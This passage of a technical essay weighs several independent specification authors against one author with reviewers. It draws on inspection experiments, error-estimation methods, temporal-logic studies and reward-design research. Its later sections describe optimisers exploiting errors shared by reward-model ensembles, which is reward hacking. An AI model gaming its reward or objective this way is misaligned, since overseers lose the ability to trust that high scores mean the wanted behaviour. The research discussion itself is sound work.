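A rough lower limit on the gain can be estimated with less data. In Popov and Strigini's model, the probability that two versions are both wrong is at most p_max times the probability that one is wrong, where p_max is the probability that a version contains the most common error. If a team is confident that no mistake gets into more than one finished text in ten, a second author reduces errors at least tenfold, provided that somebody always recognises the correct text. In the warehouse example, p_max is 0.4, so errors fall by a factor of at least 2.5, and the actual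 factor is 3.0. But teams estimate p_max from the mistakes they have noticed, and those that remain in finished texts may be of a different kind.

For each error found during review, the team could also record how many of the texts contained it and which reviewers missed it. If a growing proportion of the errors found in later reviews appear in several texts, the gain from extra authors is probably falling.

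Such a record would not necessarily favour a single author, because extra hours may not remove a shared misreading from that author's text either. If one warehouse author used the whole budget to perfect every clause except recharging, 2.0% of runs would still be wrong, compared with 2.1% for a vote among three ordinary authors.

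## What review of a single specification finds and misses

A team that writes only one specification can spend the remaining hours on review. How much this helps depends on the review yield, which is the share of the errors in a text that a reviewer or team of reviewers finds. Experimenters usually measure this yield by planting known errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers report.

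### Inspection and ways of reading

The standard review procedure is called inspection, and Michael Fagan developed it at IBM in the 1970s. A moderator, who is not the author, picks a few inspectors and makes sure they know what the document is for. Each inspector studies it alone. They then meet, and one of them goes through the text piece by piece while the others point out errors. They list the errors without discussing how to fix them. The author then fixes the errors, and the moderator checks the corrections.

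Fagan relied on the inspection meeting to find errors. Studies in the 1990s by Votta, by Land and colleagues, and by Johnson and Tjahjono found that meetings add little to what inspectors find alone. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, write that meetings can also be used to discard false reports of faults. They recommend teams of two or three, because most people stay passive in larger meetings. They also cite estimates that a fault in the requirements costs five times as much to correct during design as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much once the program is in operation.

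Inspections of code and design documents find 57% of the defects on average, according to a literature review from the 1990s. Requirements are probably harder to inspect. Inspectors can compare code with the specification, but they have to compare the specification with what the customer wants, which may not be written down.

Inspectors traditionally read in whatever way they liked, known as ad hoc reading, or worked from a checklist. Either way, each inspector looks for every kind of fault, and they may well all find the same ones. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) gave each reviewer a different "scenario", a systematic procedure for finding one class of faults. For the warehouse objective, one reviewer might list every event the robot can detect and look for the clause that covers it. Another might find every "before"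 and "until" and check what the text requires afterwards.

The experiment involved 48 graduate students in sixteen teams of three, and each team inspected two requirements documents. Teams that used scenarios found significantly more faults than the others, while checklists worked no better than ad hoc reading. According to a University of Maryland summary of such experiments, reviewers who used scenarios were better at finding the faults their scenario covered and no worse at finding the rest. Kantorowitz and colleagues report that when the researchers repeated the comparison with professionals, the professionals found more faults than the students, but almost all the statistical tests gave the same results.

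In a related method, each reviewer reads the document from the perspective of someone who will use it, such as a tester, designer or user. The University of Maryland group had NASA professionals try both this method and NASA's usual way of reading, and found it effective on generic documents for both individuals and teams. Giving reviewers different tasks resembles having authors use different methods, since a reviewer following one procedure may find errors that a reviewer following another would miss.

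### Nine teams and 99 planted faults

In 1990, Johnny Martin and W. T. Tsai proposed N-fold inspection, in which several teams inspect the same document without seeing one another's findings. They tested it on a 22-page set of requirements for a railway traffic control system, where they had planted 99 faults of six kinds. The inspectors were fourth-year students at the University of Minnesota, working in nine or ten teams of three, and each team had six hours.

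*An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (Schneider, Martin and Tsai, 1992) repeated the experiment with nine teams and confirmed that a single inspection finds few of the faults. Kantorowitz and colleagues report that the average team found 35.1% of the faults and that all nine together found 77 of 99 (77.8%).

If each team had an equal and independent chance q of finding any given fault, k teams would together find a share 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ of the faults. For nine teams with a yield of 35.1%, this gives 1 − 0.649⁹, or 98.0%. The teams would then have missed only two faults, but they missed 22. They found about as many faults as three or four independent teams would have.

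Kantorowitz and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment at the Technion in Israel on two shorter documents, a two-page description of an information system for a costume shop and a three-page description of a missile launcher. The last column of the table shows the formula above applied to their results.

| Document and inspectors | Planted faults | Teams | Average team | All teams together | All teams, if misses were independent |
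|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control, final-year students | 99 | 9 | 35.1% | 77.8% | 98.0% |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 18 | 7 | 38.9% | 83.3% | 96.8% |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 17 | 8 | 36.0% | 76.4% | 97.2% |
| Missile launcher, after one year of study | 17 | 7 | 20.1% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| Costume shop, after one year of study | 18 | 8 | 22.9% | 62.1% | 87.5% |

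The likely cause of the gap is that some faults are hard for every team, so reviewers have a difficulty function, as authors do. In one costume-shop experiment, six of the seven teams found the two easiest faults, and no team found the three hardest. Differences in skill between teams cannot explain the gap, because with the same average yield they would lead independent teams to find slightly more faults together than the last column shows.

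Teams given 40 minutes to review the costume-shop document did roughly as well as teams given 20. Adding another team would have helped, although each additional team adds less than the one before. Reviewers of a longer document would presumably need more than 20 minutes before extra time stopped helping.

Kantorowitz and colleagues summarise their results in a model with two numbers. If one ranks the faults from easiest to hardest, a team has a 90% chance of finding the first. The chance then falls in a straight line and reaches zero after a fraction M of the faults. The rest are invisible to everyone. Averaging over the faults shows that k teams together find roughly

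M × [1 − 1/(0.9(k + 1))].

In the model, M is the largest share of faults that any number of teams would find. It was about 0.8 for final-year students and 0.6 for those with one year of study. With M = 0.8, the model predicts that one team finds 36% of the faults, three find 58% and nine find 71%, and that a fifth remain however many teams are added. The researchers propose M as a measure of the inspectors' expertise and guess that it is 0.9 for professionals.

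The limit may be less firm than the model implies. The estimate of M counts every fault that no team found as impossible to find, but some may only have been very hard to find. For the railway document, nine teams found 78%, more than the model's 71%.

These yields also depend on the kinds of fault the experimenters planted. The planted faults in the two shorter documents were missing information, missing functions, and contradictions or ambiguities. Author A's recharging clause has none of these defects, so a reviewer who doesn't know what the manager wanted can't tell that it is wrong. Yields for planted faults may therefore overstate how many errors like this one reviewers would find.

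### Estimating how many errors remain

If two reviewers check a real specification separately, the team can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many errors both missed, even without a list of planted errors to compare against. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

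Suppose the first reviewer of the warehouse objective finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. If her 10 are half, there are 20 in all, and 4 are still in the text. In symbols, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors and share m of them, the estimated total is

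n₁ × n₂ / m.

The estimate is unstable because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 7 instead of 6 would lower the estimated number of unfound errors to 2, and an overlap of 5 would raise it to 7.

The method also assumes that each reviewer is just as likely to find an error the other missed as one the other found. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the objective contains ten more errors that neither reviewer can recognise, because both misunderstand the warehouse in the same way. Their lists do not change, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30, and 14 errors remain instead of 4.

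The estimate is too low even if no error is completely invisible. Say there are ten easy errors, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.9, and twenty hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average each reviewer finds 11 errors and they share 8.3. The estimate is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or 14.6. Together they have found 13.7, so they conclude that about one error is left when there are really sixteen. In general, if p is the probability that a reviewer finds a given error, large samples lead to an estimate of about

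true total × E[p]² / E[p²].

This estimate is below the true total unless all errors are equally easy to find. Differences in difficulty lead separate reviewers to think they have found nearly everything, just as they lead separate authors to make the same errors.

For the railway document, the size of the bias follows from the model with M = 0.8. Two teams would each find about 36 of the 99 faults, with 21 in common, and would estimate a total of 59. Together they would have found 50, so they would expect 9 more when 49 actually remained.

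Giving reviewers different tasks can cause the opposite bias. Suppose a specification has ten timing errors and ten omissions. One reviewer finds 90% of the timing errors and 10% of the omissions, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 10 errors on average, but they have only 1.8 in common, so the formula estimates 56 errors instead of 20. A team that assigns reviewers different scenarios should therefore not use the simple formula to decide whether to stop reviewing.

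*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* describes simpler ways to decide whether a document needs another inspection. One is to compare the number of defects found with the average for past documents. An unusually high number suggests a poor document, and a low one suggests a poor inspection. But a low number may also mean that the document is good, and a poor inspection of a poor document may find an average number, so that the team notices neither problem. A team can also plant errors, as in the N-fold experiments. If reviewers find 60% of the planted errors, the team assumes they have found 60% of the real ones. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and nobody can plant the errors that come from a misunderstanding the whole team shares.

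All these methods are more useful as warnings than as reassurance. If the overlap suggests that many errors remain and the reviewers had similar tasks, another review is probably worthwhile. A low estimate may only mean that the reviewers think alike.

### People who check formulas

A formal objective has an exact meaning, but reviewers can still miss mistakes in it. Greenman and colleagues began studying misunderstandings of temporal logic after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Two of the researchers noticed it, but the speaker did not, and neither did an audience with some knowledge of LTL.

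They surveyed 90 students, then 57 more, then 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and finally asked 11 students to think aloud as they answered. Participants wrote formulas, put formulas into English and, in all but the first survey, decided whether a particular run satisfied a formula. Participants were better at reading formulas than writing them, which is encouraging for review. But they often misread "eventually" and "until", and Author A's clause uses "until".

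Even a reviewer who reads A's formula correctly may approve it. To reject it, the reviewer has to think of a run that satisfies the formula and still goes wrong, such as the one that strands the robot on its second trip.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested people on this harder task using signal temporal logic, which extends LTL with time limits and measured quantities such as distance. The 62 participants, mostly members of the public, looked at maps for a game of capture the flag in which a blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players. For each map, they read a specification of the blue team's plans and had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each participant judged 30 specifications and received 67 cents per correct answer, with a further $25 for the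 best score.

Participants' average accuracy was 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Most of the participants' answers were right for valid specifications and wrong for specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

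This bias is especially harmful in a reviewer, because review is meant to catch invalid texts. The researchers found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data, although the participants in that data scored better overall. Those participants had trained in LTL, chose between two answers, and judged one run at a time.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods were more accurate, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The thirteen who described themselves as familiar were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Some participants saw the specification as a formula, others as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but it did not make them measurably more accurate. Reading the symbols is therefore less of a difficulty than imagining everything the specification permits.

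The same laboratory then tried to improve the results by making people work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, recruited 55 participants for a simpler game in which a robot must reach a target within 30 steps and keep away from stationary opponents. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. In two of the three groups, participants had to draw routes that satisfied the specification before they answered. They needed three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. In one of these groups, software rejected routes that broke the specification.

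| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes required, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and guessing would score 50%. These figures exclude eight people who gave up and four who thought aloud. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time without a clear benefit, but with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

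The routes may explain why drawing them did not help more. Of those drawn without feedback, 34% violated the specification they were meant to illustrate. When a specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly had drawn more routes that satisfied it than those who answered correctly. They had found three winning routes without looking for a losing one. One participant instead imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. If that robot could not get caught, the participant only had to check whether it would reach the target in time.

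This second experiment did not confirm that people are better at judging valid specifications than invalid ones. Its higher accuracy is not evidence of progress, because participants chose between two answers instead of three. Hurley and colleagues consider 60% to 70% accuracy unacceptable for most practical uses.

Taking the majority verdict of several reviewers would add little. If every reviewer were right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 72% of the time. On the hardest question, which only 32% of participants answered correctly, the majority would be right 24% of the time.

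Professional reviewers should do better than these participants because they have more time, know the machine, and have more at stake than a few dollars. But the experiments gave participants a simple goal they could fully understand, such as "reach the target in 30 steps", whereas a warehouse manager's wishes are vaguer.

### Whether reviewers notice what is missing

Independent authors have one clear advantage over reviewers: they start without a draft. A reviewer who sees a draft first may accept its wording and list of topics as the starting point and correct only the details, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the draft omits loss of network contact, nothing in it will remind the reviewer to consider the network. A second author might also omit the topic, but not because of the first author's draft.

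The inspection experiments give some support to this worry. In one experiment by Kantorowitz and colleagues, the instructor forgot to tell the students to look also for missing information and functions. The students found only a few faults of those kinds, and the researchers discarded the results. Students who were told to look for them found many more, so a simple instruction removes part of the problem.

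It does not seem to remove all of it. Of the 18 faults in the costume-shop document, 7 were contradictions and 11 were omissions. If the researchers numbered the faults in their results as they did in their list, the three that no team found were all omissions. The document did not mention online help, define what an invoice contains, or distinguish seasonal stock from the rest. Four of the five faults that most teams found were contradictions. With so few faults this could be partly chance, but reviewers can find a contradiction by comparing two parts of the document, whereas they need their own knowledge to notice an omission.

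None of these experiments compared people who had read a draft with people who had not. The students may have missed some omissions because they knew too little about costume shops, in which case an author who had not read the draft but had the same knowledge would have missed them too.

Checklists are the usual remedy for omissions. An entry such as "What does the robot do when it loses contact?" prompts the reviewer to consider the topic even if the draft never mentions it. But a checklist only covers omissions that someone has already thought of, and in Porter and colleagues' experiment checklists were no better than unguided reading. Scenarios did better, perhaps because they give the reviewer a task. A reviewer who has to find a clause for every sensor reading and every failure message will consider the network without having to remember to.

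Translating the draft into another notation has a similar effect, because the translator has to decide what every sentence means. Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues note that people often report finding omissions, conflicts and ambiguities when they turn informal requirements into a formal language, although there is little quantitative evidence. But the translator still follows the draft, and may accurately translate a clause that is wrong.

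Well-chosen examples can help. The warehouse manager may not see the flaw in "visit the charger before the battery becomes low", but would immediately object to a run that ends with the robot stranded in an aisle. Hurley and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers should not choose the examples themselves, because many pick ones that confirm the text. They propose having software look for unusual cases instead. Signal temporal logic can measure how close a run comes to breaking a formula, and runs that barely satisfy the formula are good candidates. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is right, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer. Neither group tested its proposal in these experiments.

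Simulation finds such runs without anyone having to imagine them, but only under the conditions that the programmers have included. The problem with A's clause shows up if the simulated robot makes twenty deliveries and its battery runs flat, but not if the robot stops after one. A simulator in which the network never fails will not reveal that the objective ignores network failures, and the same person may have left those failures out of both the simulator and the objective.

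Language models could produce more examples and criticisms than a human reviewer has time for. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had models write critiques of text summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without help. Those models were much weaker than current ones, but their task was also easier than reviewing a specification, because a reader can check a summary against the original text, while a reviewer has no such text for the manager's wishes. A model that reviews a clause it wrote may also repeat its original misreading, just as programs by the same model often failed together in Nogueira and colleagues' study.

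A reviewer can also avoid much of the anchoring by writing down what the objective should contain before reading the draft. For the warehouse robot, half an hour would be enough to list the situations that matter and describe one acceptable and one unacceptable run for each. These notes would be a short second specification, and comparing them with the draft would show that the draft ignores the network, provided the reviewer had thought of the network.

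## What changes when the versions are specifications

A team can write complete second and third versions of a specification and compare them clause by clause, instead of relying on a reviewer's short notes. Research on N-version programming is only a partial guide to how well this works, because specifications differ from programs in ways that affect the comparison.

### Comparing texts instead of outputs

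A team can usually resolve a disagreement between two programs by checking the specification, but when two specifications disagree, there is no higher document to check. The team has to ask the person whose wishes count, who is the manager in the case of the warehouse robot.

Programs also have to do something in every situation, so a gap in their specification tends to show up as a difference in behaviour. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such gaps in the 5G mobile standard. The standard does not define how to handle certain valid messages in some states, so products that all follow it behave differently when those messages arrive. Someone writing a specification, however, can leave the case out. A temporal logic formula that never mentions network contact permits any behaviour while contact is lost, so three formulas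 that all omit it agree about every such run. Comparing the formulas reveals the gap only if at least one author has written a rule for it.

On the other hand, a team can compare specifications before the robot starts work and give it one corrected text, so the robot doesn't need to take a vote. This avoids a difficulty that Bishop describes with voting between programs. If two trains approach the same junction, either may wait, but the programs must all choose the same one, and a separate vote on each signal may not give a consistent result. Programmers therefore have to agree on the points at which their programs vote, which may make the programs more alike.

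Independent specifications need a common vocabulary. If one describes robots "inside the aisle" and another describes robots "near the shelves", software cannot compare their formulas. But a common vocabulary can also cause shared errors, because nobody can write a clause on lost network contact if the agreed terms don't include it.

A formula's verdict on a run is either true or false, so any two formulas that are wrong about a run agree about it. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, work out how this limits comparison. If each of N versions is wrong on a case with probability p, independently of the others, they disagree with probability

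1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

On the recharging runs, where p is 0.4, at least one of two authors is wrong 64% of the time, but they disagree only 48% of the time. In the other 16%, both are wrong and agree, so comparing their texts does not reveal the error. If the texts gave a number instead, such as the charge at which the robot must turn back, two wrong authors would often give different numbers.

Comparing formulas over all possible runs makes up for part of this loss. Suppose a third author writes F(charging), which only requires the robot to charge at some point. Like Author A's (¬low) U charging, this formula accepts the run that strands the robot on its second trip. But only F(charging) accepts a run in which the battery is low before the first charge. When the team discusses that run with the manager, they may discover A's mistake too.

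### Reconciling the clause on people in aisles

Suppose the manager wants the robot to keep clear of people, and Authors A and B write the following clauses for an aisle:

- Author A: "The robot and a person shall never be in the aisle at the same time." As a formula: G(¬(inside ∧ person)).
- Author B: "The robot shall never enter the aisle while a person is in it." As a formula: G(¬(entering ∧ person)).

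To reconcile them, the team first looks for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other. A solver, which is a program that searches for cases meeting given logical conditions, can do this in two searches. It finds no run that satisfies A's formula and violates B's, since a robot that is entering the aisle already counts as inside it. The opposite search produces this run:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 and ever after |
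|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | enters the empty aisle | drives on | drives on | stands outside the aisle |
| Person | elsewhere | walks into the aisle | in the aisle | in the aisle |

The run violates A's formula at step 2. It satisfies B's, because the aisle was empty when the robot entered.

Next, the reconciler, who settles the differences, asks the manager about it. People are poor judges of formulas, so the reconciler describes events: "The robot is halfway along an empty aisle when somebody walks in. What should it do?" The question is also open, so the manager can give an answer that neither author wrote. The manager replies that the robot should stop and wait until the person has left.

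By that standard, A's rule is too strict. People can walk in at any time, so the robot could only be sure of obeying the rule by staying out of the aisle, and it would never deliver a parcel there. B's rule is too lenient because it lets the robot keep driving towards the person.

The reconciler then corrects the text. A first attempt keeps B's formula and adds G(¬(inside ∧ person ∧ moving)). To check it, the reconciler tries a run in which the robot brakes as soon as the person appears. The new formula rejects even this run, because the robot is still moving at the step when the person walks in. The rule has to allow time for braking. If X(x) means that x holds at the next step, and t stands for "inside ∧ person", the second attempt is

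G(¬(entering ∧ person)) ∧ G(¬(t ∧ X(t ∧ moving))).

The robot shall not enter an occupied aisle. If a person walks in while the robot is there, the robot shall stop by the next step and stand still until the person has left.

Finally, the reconciler compares the corrected formula with both drafts. Vouk and McAllister describe a similar check for modified programs, in which programmers list in advance the cases where the old and new versions should differ. Any other difference needs investigating. Here, the corrected formula should differ from B's only on runs where the robot keeps moving after a person has walked in, and from A's only on runs where a person walks in and the robot reacts correctly.

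A's draft was too strict and B's too lenient, so they were never wrong about the same run, and every error caused a disagreement. Bishop reports the same pattern in some of the reactor-protection programs from the Project on Diverse Software (PODS). One program always gave a 1 when it failed and the other always gave a 0, so the two could not fail together. A team could try to arrange this by asking one author to forbid anything doubtful and another to forbid only what is clearly dangerous. Whether authors could keep to such instructions is an open question.

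Software can now do parts of this work. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used software to formalise each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and a solver to look for differences between the versions. One pair of requirements gave thresholds for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute. The solver's counterexamples turn such an overlap into a concrete state, such as a flow of exactly 200. After clarification, all five formalisations of every requirement agreed. This shows that the software now formalises each requirement consistently, but not that the result is what a clinician would want. *ClarifySTL* (2026) presents a system that generates several formulas from one requirement, translates them back into English and turns the differences into questions for the user.

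### Where a wrong ruling can enter

The manager may be thinking only of the run described in the question. "Stop and wait" makes sense if somebody has come to fetch a box, but during a fire the same rule could leave a robot blocking the way out. The reconciler can guard against this by asking a second question about a situation where the ruling would do harm.

The manager's stated wishes may also differ from what the manager actually wants. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, and warns that this measure could mislead designers if the person's answers do not reflect their true beliefs.

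The reconciler can also introduce errors by recording the answer wrongly, as in the first attempt above, or by not asking at all. A reconciler may be tempted to adopt whatever most of the authors wrote, which amounts to a vote. A wrong ruling removes the disagreement, so comparing the texts again will not reveal the mistake.

### Evidence from software projects

*PODS* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986), an evaluation of diverse software and the specification language X-SPEX, gives some reason to think that comparing specifications would work. Five of the project's seven requirements faults appeared in only one program, so comparison with the other two teams' work could expose them.

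But running programs against each other cannot reveal a misreading that all three teams share. A later rerun uncovered a fault common to the original programs, which the researchers had considered perfect. Bishop attributes the fault to an incorrect acceptance test. In effect, somebody had wrongly decided what the correct output was, and comparing the programs with each other could not have corrected that decision.

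In the KFK reactor-trip experiment, two of the three programs had the same fault in ten cases. In a 2-out-of-3 vote, the two wrong programs would have overruled the correct one, but someone who investigated every disagreement could have found all ten. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, on NASA's 20 navigation programs, reports that fewer than 12% of the 61 faults were correlated. Some of the shared faults appeared in as many as 14 programs, but most were trivial and easy to find by testing. Only two were difficult, and both were caused by ambiguities in the specification.

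These faults arose when programmers interpreted a specification, so they are only indirect evidence about people who write one. A few projects used several specifications. Of these, Ramamoorthy and colleagues' check of two formal specifications came closest to the reconciliation described above.

Bishop is cautious about using several specifications routinely. He notes that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by gaps and ambiguities, but he is less sure that diverse specifications prevent common design faults, and he warns that the specifications may not be equivalent. This is a serious risk if a team builds a separate program from each specification, because two programs may disagree even though each follows its own specification. If the team plans to reconcile the specifications, it is looking for such differences.

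Kelly and Avizienis's three specifications all came from one author, but even then a change of language can help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming task that did not specify how to treat an empty word. A language model, Qwen3.6-Flash, formalised the task 30 times in the direct condition, producing 22 valid results. Thirteen of these were equivalent, so a vote would have chosen their interpretation. Another plausible reading appeared in only a small minority. When the researchers compared the most common results in two specification languages, the two readings clearly conflicted, and the researchers could identify a specific decision for the user to make. This is a single case, but it suggests that even one author may benefit from writing a clause in two notations.

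### Reward functions written by hand

The dispute about N versions also came up in an early online forum discussion about having separate teams design an AI's goals. One participant pointed out that the teams' mistakes would not be independent and quoted the abstract of Hatton's paper. But Hatton's figures for the gain from voting came from programs written to one specification, so they are weak evidence about teams that write the goals themselves.

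Written reward functions are harder to compare than formulas. Two functions can give different numbers to every run and still lead to the same behaviour, for example if one is twice the other. Comparing what a robot does under each is more informative. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, because the designer had only certain situations in mind when writing it.

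Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, applied this idea to several rewards written by the same person. In one study, 30 people set the numbers in a reward for moving around five small grid worlds. In another, 60 people set them for a robot arm that had to move near a person and a vase. With joint design, participants adjusted one reward until it worked in all the environments. With independent design, they wrote a separate reward for each environment, and software combined them.

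The software combines the rewards on the assumption that each one produces behaviour close to what the designer wants in its own environment. It scores each possible "true" reward by how well it explains all these behaviours, and the robot plans with an average of the possible rewards, weighted by their scores. On average, independent design took 51% less time and reduced regret in new environments by 70%. Regret is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible.

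This is one of the few experiments on objectives to measure both effort and quality, but it isn't a test of several authors. The participants also saw the path that the robot should take, so they couldn't misunderstand what somebody wanted. The software treats each reward as separate evidence, so if a designer makes the same mistake in all five environments, the software counts it five times.

The advantage of independent design also depended on how the task was divided. In follow-up studies with the grid worlds, independent design did better when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. The methods performed about equally well when environments contained two types or all five. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

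For the warehouse, the result suggests dividing the work by situation instead of by author. One person could write separate rules for a quiet night, a busy afternoon and a network failure, then look for conflicts, so nobody else would have to learn how the warehouse works. Software could suggest further situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that searches for informative driving scenarios. With simulated designers, the method improved rewards more than choosing scenarios at random or by apparent difficulty. In one useful scenario, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two human-driven vehicles.

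Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) show in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* how often experts working separately make errors in even a simple reward. They asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a creature in a small grid, so that it would be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible. Food and water were in different corners, the creature could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Each expert chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

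Sixteen of the 30 experts (53%) submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout of the grid. The most common cause was the habit of ranking the four states from worst to best and giving them matching numbers, which 83% of all the experts did. For example, one expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time.

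The best policy under this ranking is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable. The creature earns 0.3 at every step there, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back, hungry and thirsty, on which it loses 1 per step.

A majority vote would not have helped these experts. In a random group of three of the 30, at least two have a faulty reward 55% of the time, slightly more often than one expert alone. All three are faulty only 14% of the time. In the other 86% of cases, at least one reward is sound, and someone who compared the behaviours and recognised the right one could choose it.

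The choice of test cases would matter, though. 25 of the 30 rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. A team that compared behaviours only in the adjacent-corner layouts would miss most of the errors.

### Reward models learned from people's choices

A learned reward, or reward model, has no written clauses. Researchers show people pairs of responses from a language model, record which one they prefer, and train a neural network to give the preferred response a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response y₂ to y₁ is σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), where r is the score and σ converts any number into a probability. If two reward models disagree about a response, a person can judge the response and add that judgement to the training data, but can't correct a faulty clause.

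In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether combining five reward models into an ensemble makes the reward more reliable. They trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each by repeating only the final stage of training with different seeds. Reward models from different base models are a little like work by separate authors, while those from the same base model are more like several drafts by one author.

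On familiar data, the reward models were almost equally accurate, but when picking the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different base models chose different ones more than half the time. Averaging the scores of five models helped. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the original system's 85.3% of the time when a single model made the selection, 87.3% when five from the same base model did, and 90% when five from different base models did.

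Training a language model to earn a high score from the ensemble exposed errors that the ensemble's members shared. The share of answers written as lists rose to about half, though only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble didn't prevent these changes because all its members gave such responses high scores.

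The inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from a fixed usage profile and did not depend on the programs' mistakes. A system that optimises an objective, by contrast, searches for whatever scores well, including cases where the objective is wrong. A planner could do the same with the warehouse specification. A loophole that all three authors left might affect one run in a thousand under ordinary conditions, but most runs once the planner finds that using it saves time.

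Later work has mostly confirmed this limit. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ways to reduce the computation that ensembles need, such as giving several reward models a common base or averaging their parameters into one model. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' results, a common base probably also makes the models' errors more alike. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems using several evaluators instead of one. The reward rose more smoothly, but late in training, accuracy still fell while the evaluators' scores kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

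*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports a better result for a system that fills in missing parts of images. The individual reward models were biased towards certain brightness, composition and colour schemes. An ensemble of them did best across the benchmarks, and the researchers think their different biases cancelled out.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what averaging can and cannot remove. If J evaluators have equally variable errors with an average correlation ρ between them, their mean is as reliable as that of

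J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. In one of their tests, four evaluators were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such evaluators would be worth only 1.8. Optimisation adds to the problem. Their upper bound on how far the winning response's score exceeds its true quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 32 candidates instead of 2, the part of the bound due to search is 2.2 times as large.

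They also prove that the evaluators' scores cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose a response's true quality were higher by some amount h and every evaluator's error were lower by h. The scores would be the same, so nobody could tell the two cases apart without outside evidence. Likewise, agreement among three specifications cannot show whether they share an error, because their verdicts are the same whether or not the manager would accept them.

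In a small test on 120 mathematics problems, evaluators chose among 32 answers to each. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The average of five evaluators picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems and the best single evaluator for 7.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The missing equal-effort trial

None of these studies shows whether several authors are better than one for the same effort. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model only to judge results, so they did not compare five small models with one that used as much compute. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared several specification authors with one author and reviewers, working the same total hours, by counting the errors left in their texts. Older research on requirements may include such a trial.

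Ratner and colleagues' method suggests how to run such a trial. Experimenters could fix a true objective in advance, hide it from the participants, and score each team's final text on new runs. They would let participants question somebody who knows the objective but answers as vaguely as a real manager, instead of showing them the correct behaviour. The experimenters would also have to count that person's time.

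## How to divide a fixed budget between authors and reviewers

Until somebody runs such a trial, a team has to calculate which plan is likely to leave fewer errors, and it needs an assumption about how much an hour of work achieves. Salako explains that this assumption cannot come from the standard models of shared error, because they take each team's way of working as given. A team's budget is part of its way of working, and a smaller budget changes which versions it is likely to write. Comparing two low-budget versions with one high-budget version therefore requires stating how effort affects quality.

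The model here uses an effort exponent, a, which measures how fast errors fall as effort rises. The model doesn't come from any of the studies described so far, and nobody has tested it. Its inputs are invented unless they come from a study.

### How much shared error redundancy can bear

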